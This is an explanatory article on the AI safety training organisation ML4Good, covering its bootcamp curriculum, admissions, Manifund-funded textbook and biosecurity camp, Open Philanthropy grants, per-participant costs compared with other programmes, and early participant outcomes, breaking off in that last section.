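# Manifund and the funding of ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps

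## What is ML4Good, and what happens at its bootcamps?

ML4Good, short for "Machine Learning for Good", runs free residential bootcamps that prepare people to work on AI safety, the research and policy work intended to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers didn't intend. Donors pay to train newcomers because they think the field has too few capable people, and because many students and professionals who could contribute have never encountered its arguments or technical tools. Much of the money for the camps came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. People connected with ML4Good also raised money for related projects on Manifund, a US charity whose website lets projects ask publicly for donations.

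### From EffiSciences to a full-time organisation

ML4Good started in 2022 inside EffiSciences, a French non-profit founded that January to work on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie headed its AI safety unit. In a mid-2023 review of the unit's first year, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet describe an organisation with four employees and about 20 volunteers that tried to draw students into the field through accredited courses at leading French universities, talks, study groups and hackathons. Two hackathons attracted about 150 students, but the organisers concluded that they had spent too much time and money on them. Introductory talks rarely led people to get involved, and the organisers came to think that people needed one-to-one contact first. They rated the ten-day bootcamp, run twice by then, as their best programme.

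Carolina Oliveira, who later helped to run ML4Good, gave much the same account of its origin in a 2025 interview with Gergő Gaspar. She said the founder tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and that the bootcamp proved the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. Both accounts come from insiders judging their own work, and nobody compared the formats under equal conditions.

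The bootcamps spread to other countries before they had permanent staff. Alumni of the first French camp formed a group in Lausanne, which ran its own camp in February 2023. EffiSciences helped Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner organise one in Germany, and offered local groups teachers, coding exercises and advice on logistics. By mid-2025, ML4Good listed camps in Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy.

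The break with EffiSciences is harder to date. Oliveira, who has since left, said that ML4Good had only just become a full-time operation when she joined, and that people had previously managed it one bootcamp at a time. By the first half of 2025 it had a board and two full-time staff, Oliveira and Nia (presumably Gardner), and contractors did the teaching. So the change had happened by then, though Oliveira didn't give a date or a legal form. ML4Good called itself a "non-profit project" in its call for the summer 2024 camps and again a year later, which doesn't settle whether it was registered as a separate organization.

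Ségerie went on to lead the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. Oliveira credited him with the original ML4Good curriculum and expected him to teach at the July 2025 camp.

### Getting a place, and what it costs

A typical round in 2025 drew 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places, according to Oliveira. Staff read the written forms, without using AI to sort them, and invited about 40 people to an interview of about 15 minutes. ML4Good had recently added the interview because applicants had begun to write their answers with language models, which can be used to fake enthusiasm convincingly. The three or four questions therefore dealt mostly with motives and plans, and technical background counted for less.

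That emphasis goes back at least to 2023, when Dana and colleagues argued that internships and doctoral places in AI safety were so scarce that only exceptionally able and motivated people would get through, and that organisers should expect their impact to come from a very small number of participants. This complicates the case for training newcomers, since a camp can produce more applicants for research jobs without adding anyone to the field. ML4Good had begun by recruiting mainly students, but by 2025 it had responded by looking beyond universities. Oliveira said it now wanted people with work experience too, because they were easier to place and could contribute without first completing several fellowships. Her board also believed that powerful AI might arrive soon, which made slow career paths less attractive.

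Participants pay nothing for teaching, accommodation or food. They cover their own travel, but those who cannot afford it can apply for help, which ML4Good capped at €180 a person in 2025. Participants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation, spend more than a week away from work or study, and answer surveys afterwards so that ML4Good can measure its results.

### Inside the technical bootcamp

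The early camps brought two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees to a rented lodge in the countryside. EffiSciences held the session of 31 July to 9 August 2023 in a large house at Chaignes, 40 minutes from Paris by public transport. Some later camps were bigger. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant's account, describes 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook in a remote house. The UK camps of 2024 met in Blackpool at CEEALAR, also known as the EA Hotel. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

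EffiSciences took its technical programme from the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a three-week course by the American research group Redwood Research. To fit the material into ten days, the French organisers devoted about seven hours a day to technical work at the start of the camp. Participants started with the basics of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and went on to write a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. They then learned the basics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. In the evenings, they covered a summary of a standard reading course on AI safety and heard talks by researchers. Towards the end of the camp, reading and small projects replaced the coding.

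The cut reflected the view of Dana and colleagues that most of a camp's impact lay in launching people into the field, and that a longer technical course would add little. They thought participants could keep learning afterwards in study groups and hackathons. In November 2022 EffiSciences set up four study groups of five students, most of them bootcamp alumni, but the remote groups soon stopped meeting. Weekly in-person gatherings at a Paris university did better, growing from a couple of people to about 15. Yet in 2025 Oliveira still described little follow-up beyond occasional meetups and updates, so learning after the short camp depends largely on each participant's own persistence.

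The transformer exercise shows how technical the course can get. In the version that ML4Good advertised for spring 2025, participants implemented GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch. The code must first split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a vector, a list of numbers that the network can adjust during training. A second vector marks the token's position. Then comes attention, the step that lets each token draw on the ones before it. From every token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, and combines them as follows:

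$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each query matches each key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. The mask $M$ adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, so the model can't use words it has yet to predict. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, which are then used to average the values. GPT-2 runs several of these operations in parallel, passes the output through a small ordinary neural network, and repeats the whole block (12 times in its smallest version) before it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

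Participants who have written all this know which numbers to look at when the course turns to interpretability. At the 2025 camps, participants tried interpretability techniques on GPT models and implemented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between a model's answers to train it further. They usually work in pairs or small teams, using notebooks, which are documents that mix explanations with runnable code. Some of the material comes from ARENA, a longer and more technical course for aspiring AI safety engineers.

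A participant in the UK camp of 28 March to 7 April 2024 set out a typical day in *Experience report ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*:

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 8:30–9:00 | Breakfast |
| 9:00–10:20 | Lecture, for example on transformers or RLHF |
| 10:30–12:00 | Coding in notebooks, alone or in small teams |
| 12:00–13:00 | Workshop, for example on forecasting |
| 13:00–14:00 | Lunch |
| 14:00–18:30 | Small group project, such as a literature review |
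| 18:30–19:30 | Dinner |
| 19:30–21:00 | Groups present their projects |

That makes nearly ten hours of programme, and the participant found the late sessions often became less productive. Six months later the organisers had shortened the day. A software engineer who attended the September 2024 camp in the same building reported in *ML4Good AI safety bootcamp experience report* that sessions ended at 7:30 pm, before dinner. Attendance was voluntary, but nearly everyone came to everything.

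Between coding sessions, participants attend talks and discussions on how AI might cause harm, how soon very capable systems might arrive, how companies and governments might regulate them, and how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The participant from March 2024, who was finishing a degree in AI and already knew many of the technical topics, had assumed that governance was no place for someone with that background. The governance workshops changed their mind more than anything else at the camp, because the teachers pointed to policy work that needs technical expertise, such as research on regulating the computing power that AI requires.

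Participants spend one afternoon reviewing the research on a topic they choose. The camp ends with a project, also of their choosing. The spring 2025 programme allotted two and a half days to it, up from a day and a half at the September 2024 camp. Alongside the project, participants plan their careers, discussing next steps one to one with mentors and committing to specific actions. One result was the September 2024 report, which its author wrote in a writing group that participants had formed at the camp.

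The same engineer thought that some technical sessions were too advanced for some participants and suggested parallel lectures at two levels. The engineer also warned that anyone already set on a speciality such as interpretability would spend 95% of the time on other subjects.

### Shorter camps and new audiences

Until 2025, every camp was technical, with governance as a secondary subject. ML4Good scheduled its first governance bootcamp for 17 to 27 July 2025 in France, and required no technical knowledge. Oliveira said that about 40% of the curriculum came from the technical camps. The rest was new, and the published programme included policy analysis, public speaking practice, and projects whose plans participants would "red-team", or attack to find weak points. Oliveira hoped to attract people from think tanks, people with government experience, and what she called "super-connectors".

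In 2026 ML4Good offered both tracks and shortened its camps from ten days to eight. It announced six camps for the spring. ML4Good (2026) lists four more for the autumn, with another in East Asia to follow.

| Track | Place | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Western Europe | 11–19 April |
| Technical | South Africa | 17–25 April |
| Technical | Central Europe | 6–14 May |
| Technical | Canada | 1–9 June |
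| Technical | UK | 2–10 September |
| Technical | France | 26 September–4 October |
| Governance and strategy | South Africa | 17–25 April |
| Governance and strategy | Europe | 4–12 May |
| Governance and strategy | France | 14–22 September |
| Governance and strategy | France | 19–27 October |

The governance track still includes a fair amount of machine learning, but in less depth. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is an account of the May camp in Lyon by a project manager with no background in the subject. Teachers explained the whole process of training a language model and went slowly through a diagram of how a transformer works, but participants didn't have to build one. The aim was for them to be able to read a technical paper without panicking. Other sessions covered the EU's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and Mythos, an Anthropic model with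 strong hacking abilities. The teachers contrasted its rapid development with the years that policy takes. The project manager had expected a steady argument for regulation but found people disagreeing about timelines, which interventions matter, and whether the field relies too heavily on one philosophical tradition. Participants spent the last day and a half on a project, which this participant used to apply for fellowships.

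In September 2026, ML4Good ran the European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law with EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems. This was ML4Good's biggest departure from its student origins. The five-day residential seminar in East Sussex brought together 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. The organisers sought out people with little or no previous contact with AI safety events. The teaching covered an AI system's training, testing, use as an agent and safeguards, and related each topic to decisions participants make at work, such as what to buy and how far to trust a supplier's safety claims.

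The case for the seminar differs from the case for the original camps. Hernandez (2026), in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp*, argues that Europe has no leading AI developers but is a huge market, so the lawyers and compliance officers who buy AI systems there can press for stricter contracts and scrutinize vendors more closely. Seminar participants can use their training in their current jobs if their employers let them, whereas a student at the 2022 camp would have had to change career to make use of it.

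## What did ML4Good's organisers raise on Manifund?

People who had organised or taught ML4Good camps raised $42,370 on Manifund in 2024 and 2025 for a textbook that the camps use and a short biosecurity course that copied the camps' format. The Manifund profiles of Ségerie, CeSIA and Jonathan Claybrough, who co-organised and taught ML4Good camps, list no project that paid for an ML4Good AI safety bootcamp.

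| Project | Raised | Largest gift | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Textbook (2024) | $41,070 | $39,000 from Ryan Kidd, a regrantor | Six months of work on a textbook |
| Biosecurity bootcamp by EffiSciences (2025) | $1,300 | $700 from Claybrough, one of the organisers | A camp on biological risks |

### How money moves through Manifund

Anyone seeking money on Manifund posts a public page with a plan, a minimum and a funding goal, which is the amount the organisers hope to raise. Donations remain pledges until the project reaches its minimum, and Manifund releases nothing before then. CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a proposal for a diplomatic campaign on AI, had a minimum of $150,000 and a goal of $400,000. CeSIA also had to sign a grant agreement and get Manifund's approval. In December 2025, with 30 days left, the proposal had raised nothing. When a project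 falls short of its minimum, Manifund returns the pledges. Under the 2024 wording on Manifund's *AI Safety Textbook* page, this meant the money stayed in the donor's Manifund account. When a project succeeds, Manifund credits the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws the money from there.

Manifund (2023) offered regranting to the many donors who don't know which projects deserve support. A donor gives money to the charity and divides it among regrantors, who each spend a budget at their own discretion. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had pioneered the model and distributed about $100 million through it in six months. Manifund started with far less money, but it added a rule that every regrant must be published with the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount, and the regrantor's reasons.

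Regrantors technically only recommend grants. Manifund checks each one before paying out and can veto it for any reason, though it expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. It generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries, and it applies a stricter test to grants for projects they advise.

One argument for giving one person this much freedom is speed. Manifund (2025) claims that it can get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a recommendation, and that people who decide alone will back more speculative projects than a committee would. When Manifund announced the programme in 2023, a commenter who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the same field, wrote that they made their best decisions in a team and liked that fund's practice of averaging its members' votes. Manifund replied that teamwork takes time, so it preferred to move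 fast on grants below perhaps $20,000, but that voting made sense above some threshold, such as $100,000. Kidd alone decided on the textbook grant, which fell between those figures.

For the second half of 2023, Manifund planned to allocate about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor. Its 14 regrantors had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. For 2025, it had raised $2.25 million by the time it announced its first ten regrantors. Manifund reported in *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) that 13 regrantors had given away $2 million.

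Manifund's regrantors gave about $1.1 million in the 2024 cycle if they spent the full $2 million planned for 2023, and more if they underspent in 2023. *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's dashboard of every regrant, shows that they had given $5.1 million by mid-2026. Of that, $2.0 million was in the 2025 cycle, which ran into the spring of 2026, leaving about $3.1 million for 2023 and 2024 together. None of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle went to ML4Good.

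### The textbook

In April 2024 Ségerie asked for money to finish a textbook on AI safety. By then he had taught at six ML4Good camps and had taught a course three times at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS), a leading French university. He was turning that course into a book with Jeanne Salle, who had also taught it, and a writer who goes by the single name Markov. They had worked on it for seven or eight months without funding and thought they were about halfway through.

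Most introductory courses at the time gave students a list of links to blog posts and research papers. The three writers argued on Manifund that this made learning harder than necessary. A newcomer who opened one link often had to follow several more to understand it, and different authors used different names for the same problem, or the same name for different problems. Markov had seen online study groups of 10 to 12 people shrink to two or three by the final week. He and his co-writers proposed a single text with consistent definitions, a one-page summary of each chapter, a one-paragraph summary of each section, and the proofs and algorithms in appendices. It would start with AI capabilities and risks, then cover technical approaches such as interpretability and oversight, and finish with governance.

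ML4Good provided some of the evidence that students wanted such a book. Participants in the 2023 camps in France and Germany had read early chapters, and 90% of ML4Good participants preferred them to the materials of BlueDot Impact, which runs the best-known online courses in the field. The 90% is hard to rely on because the writers didn't state how many people answered, and those who did were comparing an outside course with a text by one of their own teachers. However, the anonymous comments the writers quoted were also warm.

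Kidd runs MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He thought the field should grow 10- to 100-fold over the next 10 to 20 years, and that student groups should drive much of this growth. He thought those groups lacked ready-made curricula, particularly at universities without a course on the subject. He saw the existing textbook by the researcher Dan Hendrycks as an introduction to the field, and thought Ségerie's would go deeper into current technical research. He also liked that the book would be free and open-source, that Ségerie had tested it on students, and that it would give BlueDot some competition.

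Kidd gave just enough for the project to reach its minimum, and explained the size of the grant in unusual detail. Markov couldn't start full-time until he had six months of funding confirmed, so a smaller sum would have delayed the work. Kidd also thought that Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were unlikely to pay for it. Finally, he had five times as much to give away as the year before, which fits the deposits on Kidd's profile: $50,000 in 2023 and $250,000 in 2024. A grant of $39,000 therefore took the same share of his budget as one of $7,800 would have taken in 2023:

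$$\frac{39{,}000}{250{,}000}=\frac{7{,}800}{50{,}000}=15.6\%$$

Kidd judged that the textbook would probably have merited a $7,800 grant in 2023, so he was willing to spend $39,000 on it in 2024. This is a sensible way to spread a budget, but the larger sum partly reflects how much money he had. He gave no more than the minimum because he had other uses for the money and expected the writers to find other donors. The other three gifts on Manifund totalled $2,070.

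He also had doubts. He didn't know Markov or the proposed editor, the computer scientist Vincent Corruble, very well, and he wanted more editors who understood strategy and governance. He wondered whether the book should eventually become a wiki. He expected it to need ongoing updates, which would require long-term funding and a permanent home that the project didn't have.

That puts the grant a little outside what Manifund likes best. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, looks for young projects that need money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, and that a regrantor is especially well placed to judge. His favourite example is a grant to a researcher the regrantor had mentored. The textbook needed money quickly, but Kidd relied on Ségerie's recommendation of Markov and on the chapters he had seen. The writers later credited both Kidd's regrant and Open Philanthropy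 with paying for the first six months, so Open Philanthropy hadn't missed the project and Kidd's guess about other funders was wrong.

The writers produced the book and renamed it the AI Safety Atlas. On Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas* page in early 2025, they described nine chapters and more than 600 pages, free to read on a new website. Readers can hover over a technical term to see its definition, and most chapters have a guide for discussion leaders. Students rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7; the team's target was 4.5. The writers attributed the newer chapters' higher ratings to experience and planned to rewrite the older ones, which students said didn't connect ideas enough.

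ML4Good camps use the Atlas, which its writers listed as core reading for ML4Good's 250 participants a year. Alejandro Acelas, who was preparing a bootcamp when he commented on the page, planned to use material from the chapter on risks. He thought a talk based on the chapter left out important caveats about two biology studies, but he would still rather give such a talk at ML4Good than not.

ML4Good was also the book's largest user. The writers also counted courses at ENS and its sister school at Saclay, with about 100 students a year; AI Safety Collab, with about 80; and a course at the University of British Columbia, with 30 to 50. They took these numbers as a sign that course organisers were finding the book on their own and choosing it on merit. But about three-quarters of the students were at ML4Good or on the French courses, where Ségerie had taught and helped shape the teaching. The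 British Columbia group is better evidence of outside demand, since its organisers picked the Atlas for an introductory course and then decided to use it again.

The long-term funding that Kidd worried about didn't come quickly through Manifund. In 2025 the team asked for €47,000 to keep one person working for six months, or up to €183,000 for a year with translations, videos and paid discussion leaders. CeSIA's profile showed no completed donation to the Atlas that June. Kidd called the book "awesome" and urged others to give, but his list of grants up to November 2026 shows no further grant for it. Ségerie wrote in 2026 that thousands of students a year were using the book, though he gave no breakdown. He wrote this while asking the organisers of another project to stop using the same name.

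### The biosecurity bootcamp

In early 2025 EffiSciences tried to teach biological risks the same way as AI safety. Claybrough's *Biosecurity bootcamp by EffiSciences* proposed a five-day residential camp for students and people early in their careers. Two postdoctoral virologists, Erwan Sallard and Sriram Kumar, would lead the teaching. Participants would learn how outbreaks start and spread, study ways to prevent or contain them, and work on group projects such as modelling an epidemic or reviewing a country's pandemic plans.

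EffiSciences had set aside €5,000, enough for lodging, insurance and food but not for a cook. It had hoped for a grant from Erasmus+, the EU's education programme, but the application failed. Claybrough asked Manifund's donors to fill the gap and set out what each sum would buy:

| Extra money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| €1,000 (the minimum) | Part of the travel costs of people who couldn't otherwise come |
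| €3,000 | Help with travel for most participants |
| €5,000 | Some pay for cooks, organisers and teachers, still well below market rates |

The project raised $1,300 of its $5,500 goal. Claybrough gave the first $700 himself, and five other gifts of $20 to $250 added $600. The project wouldn't have reached its €1,000 minimum, then worth more than $1,000, without his money.

Claybrough cited ML4Good's participant surveys and Open Philanthropy's decision to pay for more ML4Good camps in 2025 as evidence that the team could run a camp. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder and chief executive, approved the grant in a two-sentence comment that cited EffiSciences' record of bringing people into AI safety in France and wished the group luck with biological risks. Both men relied on past success in AI safety, which is reasonable evidence about logistics and recruitment but weaker evidence of whether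 a week of virology and policy would change anyone's career.

The camp ran from 24 to 29 March 2025 with 14 participants from eight countries. Only three had studied biology or medicine, and nine had heard of the camp through the effective altruism community. The camp included 14 hours of lectures, eight of workshops and 13 of project work. One team came second in a youth competition run by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Another project became an online article about measuring the biological risks that AI might create. One participant later began a doctorate on bioterrorism at King's College London.

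Claybrough posted a final report in the autumn, before a collaborator had had a chance to comment. He then added a correction dated October 2025, and asked readers to trust the newer figures wherever the two disagreed. They disagree quite a lot for a group of 14 people:

| | Final report | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who completed a project | 11 | 9 |
| Participants who had already changed direction | 3 | 2 |
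| Alumni still active in the group | 11 | 9 |
| Women | 2 | 4 |
| New early careers in biosecurity | About 10 | 5–10 |
| Cost per new career | €200–€250 | €200–€400 |

Claybrough's account of what the Manifund money did changed too. Claybrough originally reported that it helped eight people from poorer or more distant places to travel, and that at least five participants would have dropped out without it. The accounts show €700 spent on travel, or less than €90 for each of the eight. In the correction, Claybrough wrote that without the money, half of the food budget would have been missing and EffiSciences would probably have shrunk or cancelled the camp. Yet the original proposal had listed food among the things that EffiSciences could already afford. Claybrough didn't withdraw the $1,300 until about August, months after the camp, so somebody else must have covered the costs until then.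 The pledges may still have given the organisers the confidence to go ahead, but more than half of the money credited to Manifund in the report was Claybrough's own gift.

The cost per career is a bigger problem. EffiSciences spent a total of €6,000, including €4,150 on the venue. With five to ten new careers, that total comes to €600 to €1,200 each, about three times the corrected estimate. This excludes around 120 hours of preparation and 40 hours of volunteer teaching, and most of the people counted as having started a career had only said that they intended to. The original report compared its figure favourably with ML4Good's results, but the comparison is only valid if both programmes' costs and careers were counted in the same way, and Claybrough didn't explain how he had counted either.

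## Who paid for the bootcamps, and how much?

Open Philanthropy is the only funder with published grants for ML4Good's AI safety camps. Those grants total at least $1.28 million, including one for a Swiss camp that alumni organised. About three-quarters of the total came from a single two-year grant. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

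| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2022–23 | Lausanne AI Alignment | $21,092 | One ten-day camp |
| June 2023 | Effective Altruism Germany | No published sum | Probably a German camp |
| Probably early 2024 | Dandelion Labs | £82,300 ($104,803) | Two UK camps |
| May 2024 | Effective Altruism Germany | €53,000 ($57,000) | One ten-day German camp |
| January 2025 | ML4Good | £114,504 ($140,382) | Camps for people early in their careers |
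| Probably mid-2025 | ML4Good | £709,496 ($954,911) | The same, over two years |

Some of these grants are easy to count twice. The 2024 German award appears both on Open Philanthropy's site and in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Germany — ML4Good Bootcamp (2024)*, which also mentions the June 2023 support. The two grants made directly to ML4Good total exactly £824,000, so adding either one to that figure would count it twice.

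The January 2025 date comes from Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps*. According to Good Ventures, the two-year grant came later. Its conversion rate of about $1.35 to the pound, compared with $1.23 in January, fits mid-2025. For the UK grant, Open Philanthropy described its funding programme in wording it had replaced by May 2024. The grant was probably for the two camps ML4Good held in Blackpool that year.

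The Swiss grant is a less certain case because Open Philanthropy described the camp without mentioning ML4Good. But the recipient was the alumni group that ran the February 2023 camp in Lausanne and planned another for that September. Open Philanthropy also gave EffiSciences $9,600 for student programmes on AI, biological risks and climate change. The total excludes this grant because it wasn't specifically for camps.

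Before 2025, the money went to the local group hosting each bootcamp. ML4Good explained the change in an early 2025 job advertisement, *Governance Curriculum Developer & Lead Instructor*, saying it had recently set up an organisation so that it could employ full-time staff and take longer-term funding.

According to the same advertisement, ML4Good had also run camps with money from Erasmus+, the EU programme that turned down EffiSciences' biosecurity camp. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* lists the first of these camps, and its position in the list suggests that it ran around the summer of 2024. Neither source gives the amount. ML4Good counted 11 camps by February 2025, and Open Philanthropy's earlier grants probably paid for about five of them: two in the UK, two in Germany and one in Switzerland. Open Philanthropy's dominance is therefore much clearer from 2025 onwards than in the first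 two years.

### What a camp costs

ML4Good began as a very cheap programme. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, put the cost at about €900 per participant in 2023, and presented this as far less than the cost of the Redwood Research course that had inspired it. Later figures are higher:

| Camp | Cost or grant | Participants | Per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
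| First two French camps, average | About €16,000 | 18 | About €900 |
| UK, grant per camp | £41,150 | 20 (assumed) | About £2,060 |
| Germany 2024, grant | €53,000 | 25 | €2,120 |
| Average camp, as of 2025 | €30,000 | 20 | €1,500 |
| Low-cost camp | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| High-cost camp | About €40,000 | 26 | About €1,540 |

The German grant would come to €2,650 per person for a typical group of 20, but *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* reports 25 participants. The last three rows come from Oliveira's interview with Gaspar. She said the biggest expense was pay for staff, including teachers, teaching assistants and a chef to cook vegan meals, followed by the venue. Two experienced assistants can manage a group of 20, but two new ones would struggle, so some camps hire four. Renting a venue is very expensive in the UK, while costs in Brazil and Colombia are much lower.

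Oliveira gave €40,000 as the historical high end, but the German grant was €53,000 and the UK grant was roughly €48,000 a camp. This may be partly because a grant can differ from what a camp actually costs. It can include a reserve or pay for organisers, and it can also leave some costs for others to cover. Oliveira also thought camps had probably cost more when people organised them one at a time, without established routines.

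Her average may also exclude the permanent staff. In August 2025, ML4Good advertised for a director at £60,000 a year (*Executive Director / Co-Executive Director*) and expected to run nine camps that year. Nine camps at €30,000 each would cost about £232,000 at mid-2025 exchange rates. Two salaries of £60,000 would bring the total to £352,000, or about £39,000 per camp and just under £2,000 per participant. That is close to what the UK grant provided.

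The total is also almost exactly what the two-year grant provides, about £355,000 a year. The match is partly luck, since the second salary is a guess and the total leaves out employers' taxes. Oliveira had also spoken of 12 camps in 2025, which would have raised the total to about £430,000. Still, the grant was large enough to pay for most of what ML4Good did. If it began in mid-2025, it would have lasted through 2026, when ML4Good was still offering its camps for free.

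The sums raised on Manifund were smaller. The $1,300 for Claybrough's biosecurity camp was about 2% of the German grant, or a little over half the cost of one participant's place. The $41,070 for the textbook was about 72% of the grant.

### What other training programmes raised on Manifund

AI Safety Camp used Manifund to pay for running its programme, whereas ML4Good used Open Philanthropy's money for that. AI Safety Camp's participants work online in small teams for about three months, alongside a job or degree, and each team has a research lead who proposed the project. The camp has no venue, food or flights to pay for, so most of its budget goes on organisers' salaries and participants' stipends.

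The organisers of the tenth AI Safety Camp posted two budgets on Manifund. The smaller was $58,000, nearly the same as the German ML4Good grant. It would have paid two organisers $7,000 a month each for four months, plus $2,000 for software. They would have got the projects started but given the teams no continuing support. The full budget was $313,000, which would have covered three organisers for six months and $185,000 in stipends for about 165 people. That is about $1,900 per participant, much of which would have gone to the participants themselves, compared with about $2,280 per participant for ten days at the German camp.

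AI Safety Camp asked donors to help it reach a $28,000 threshold on Manifund. It warned that the programme would probably end otherwise, because the organisers were running out of savings and would have to find other work. It also cited a preliminary estimate that each new AI safety researcher cost $12,000 to $30,000 in funding. The estimate came from Arb Research, which the camp had commissioned to assess its impact. Donors gave enough for the edition to go ahead.

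The next appeal was more ambitious. AI Safety Camp set out what it would do at each level of funding:

| Total raised | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | Ten projects, without a full edition |
| $40,000 | A full edition with two organisers and 25 projects |
| $70,000 | A third organiser and 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Stipends for more than 150 people and 40 projects |

The last funding step would have added $230,000 but only five projects. The organisers argued that stipends keep participants committed and let young researchers avoid side jobs. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, reported on the page for the *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that donors gave $45,115. That was 15% of the goal, but enough for a full edition. At the $40,000 level, the organisers expected to add $21,000 left over from earlier camps and pay themselves $30,500 each.

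For 2026, Ellen lowered the goal to $90,000, with a minimum of $20,000. In late January, with 41 days left, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* had no pledges yet. Ellen said the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another large funder of AI safety work, had offered to match donations to that edition.

MATS, the research programme that Kidd runs, costs far more per person. Manifund's *MATS Funding* puts the cost, excluding staff time, at about $35,000 per scholar, about the same as 15 places at the German ML4Good camp. The money pays for stipends, housing, office space, food and other expenses. Kidd wrote that donations through Manifund had allowed MATS to support about 11 more scholars. At $35,000 each, that would come to $385,000, although the donations may not have covered every scholar in full.

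MATS, like ML4Good, got much larger sums from Open Philanthropy. In May 2024, MATS received $2,381,609 through two grants to its parent organisation, listed in Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. Manifund's donors helped MATS expand a programme that already had a major funder, whereas AI Safety Camp needed their money to keep running.

### One large funder or many small donors

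AI Safety Camp came to depend on small donors after losing money from a large one. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the organisers froze $255,000 in grants that had come from it, in case its bankruptcy administrators demanded the money back. That included a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organisers ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but it was earmarked for stipends, so they couldn't use it for salaries.

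The organisers had few other funders to approach. The same person had evaluated the camp for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund in the previous round, and this time he was too busy. He told them that he probably wouldn't be very interested in most of their projects anyway, or in their work on stopping companies from building uncontrollable AI. Because both funders had relied on one person's judgement, having two of them gave the camp less protection than it appeared to. The organisers accepted part of the blame, writing that they had spent little time networking or explaining their views to funders.

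When Chen, Manifund's chief executive, approved the tenth edition, he praised the appeal for drawing donations from many people in the effective altruism community instead of one large gift from an established funder. He was glad that Manifund could help with "this kind of diversified fundraising". Small donors can keep a programme open when a busy or sceptical evaluator would let it close. But these donors came largely from one community, so their views of what is worth funding may be less varied than one would expect from so many people.

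Small donations also take effort to collect, and the organisers have to start again for each edition. Once the tenth edition was sure to go ahead, Ellen asked donors to keep giving so that the camp could plan ahead. The appeal for the eleventh warned that grant money was tight and that the programme couldn't continue without private donors.

In the appeal for the tenth edition, the organisers offered to earmark donations for whatever a donor chose. They were more reluctant by the eleventh, when a commenter suggested letting people fund only technical research or only advocacy, since many would support one and not the other. The organisers replied that they spent more than half of their time on communications and logistics for everyone, and that separate funds could cause conflict within the camp. They remained open to earmarked stipends if that would bring in more money.

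EA Funds has closed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported several projects that started at AI Safety Camp, and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

Having one main funder has made raising money easier for ML4Good. Oliveira told Gaspar that she had no complaints about the availability of funds and that ML4Good spent its money quickly. A two-year grant lets staff book venues and hire teachers without raising money before every camp. ML4Good will be at risk when the grant ends, especially if it keeps little in reserve. Replacing the grant would take about $477,000 a year, more than ten times what AI Safety Camp raised on Manifund for its eleventh edition.

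## What did participants do afterwards?

The most detailed figures on what ML4Good's participants did afterwards are also the oldest. In mid-2023, Dana and colleagues reported that 16 of the 36 participants (44%) in the first two French camps had become "highly involved" in AI safety. Since then, ML4Good and its founder have mostly published satisfaction scores and lists of participants' employers.

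### The first two camps

Dana and colleagues didn't define "highly involved", but they seem to have used it interchangeably with "highly engaged", by which they meant people who were convinced that AI safety was a serious problem and were working on it. Their examples include policy jobs, internships and places at MATS, but also writing blog posts, leading discussions on a course, and studying the subject, so a participant could qualify without a job in the field. The organisers counted the participants themselves, and didn't explain how they followed people up or what they asked.

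They also tried to estimate how much of this involvement was due to the camps. Their measure, the "counterfactual full-time equivalent", is the amount of full-time work that people would do on AI safety in the coming months because of a programme. Two people who each spend half their working week on AI safety only because of a camp would count as one. The estimate was 7.4 for the two camps together, or 3.7 per camp.

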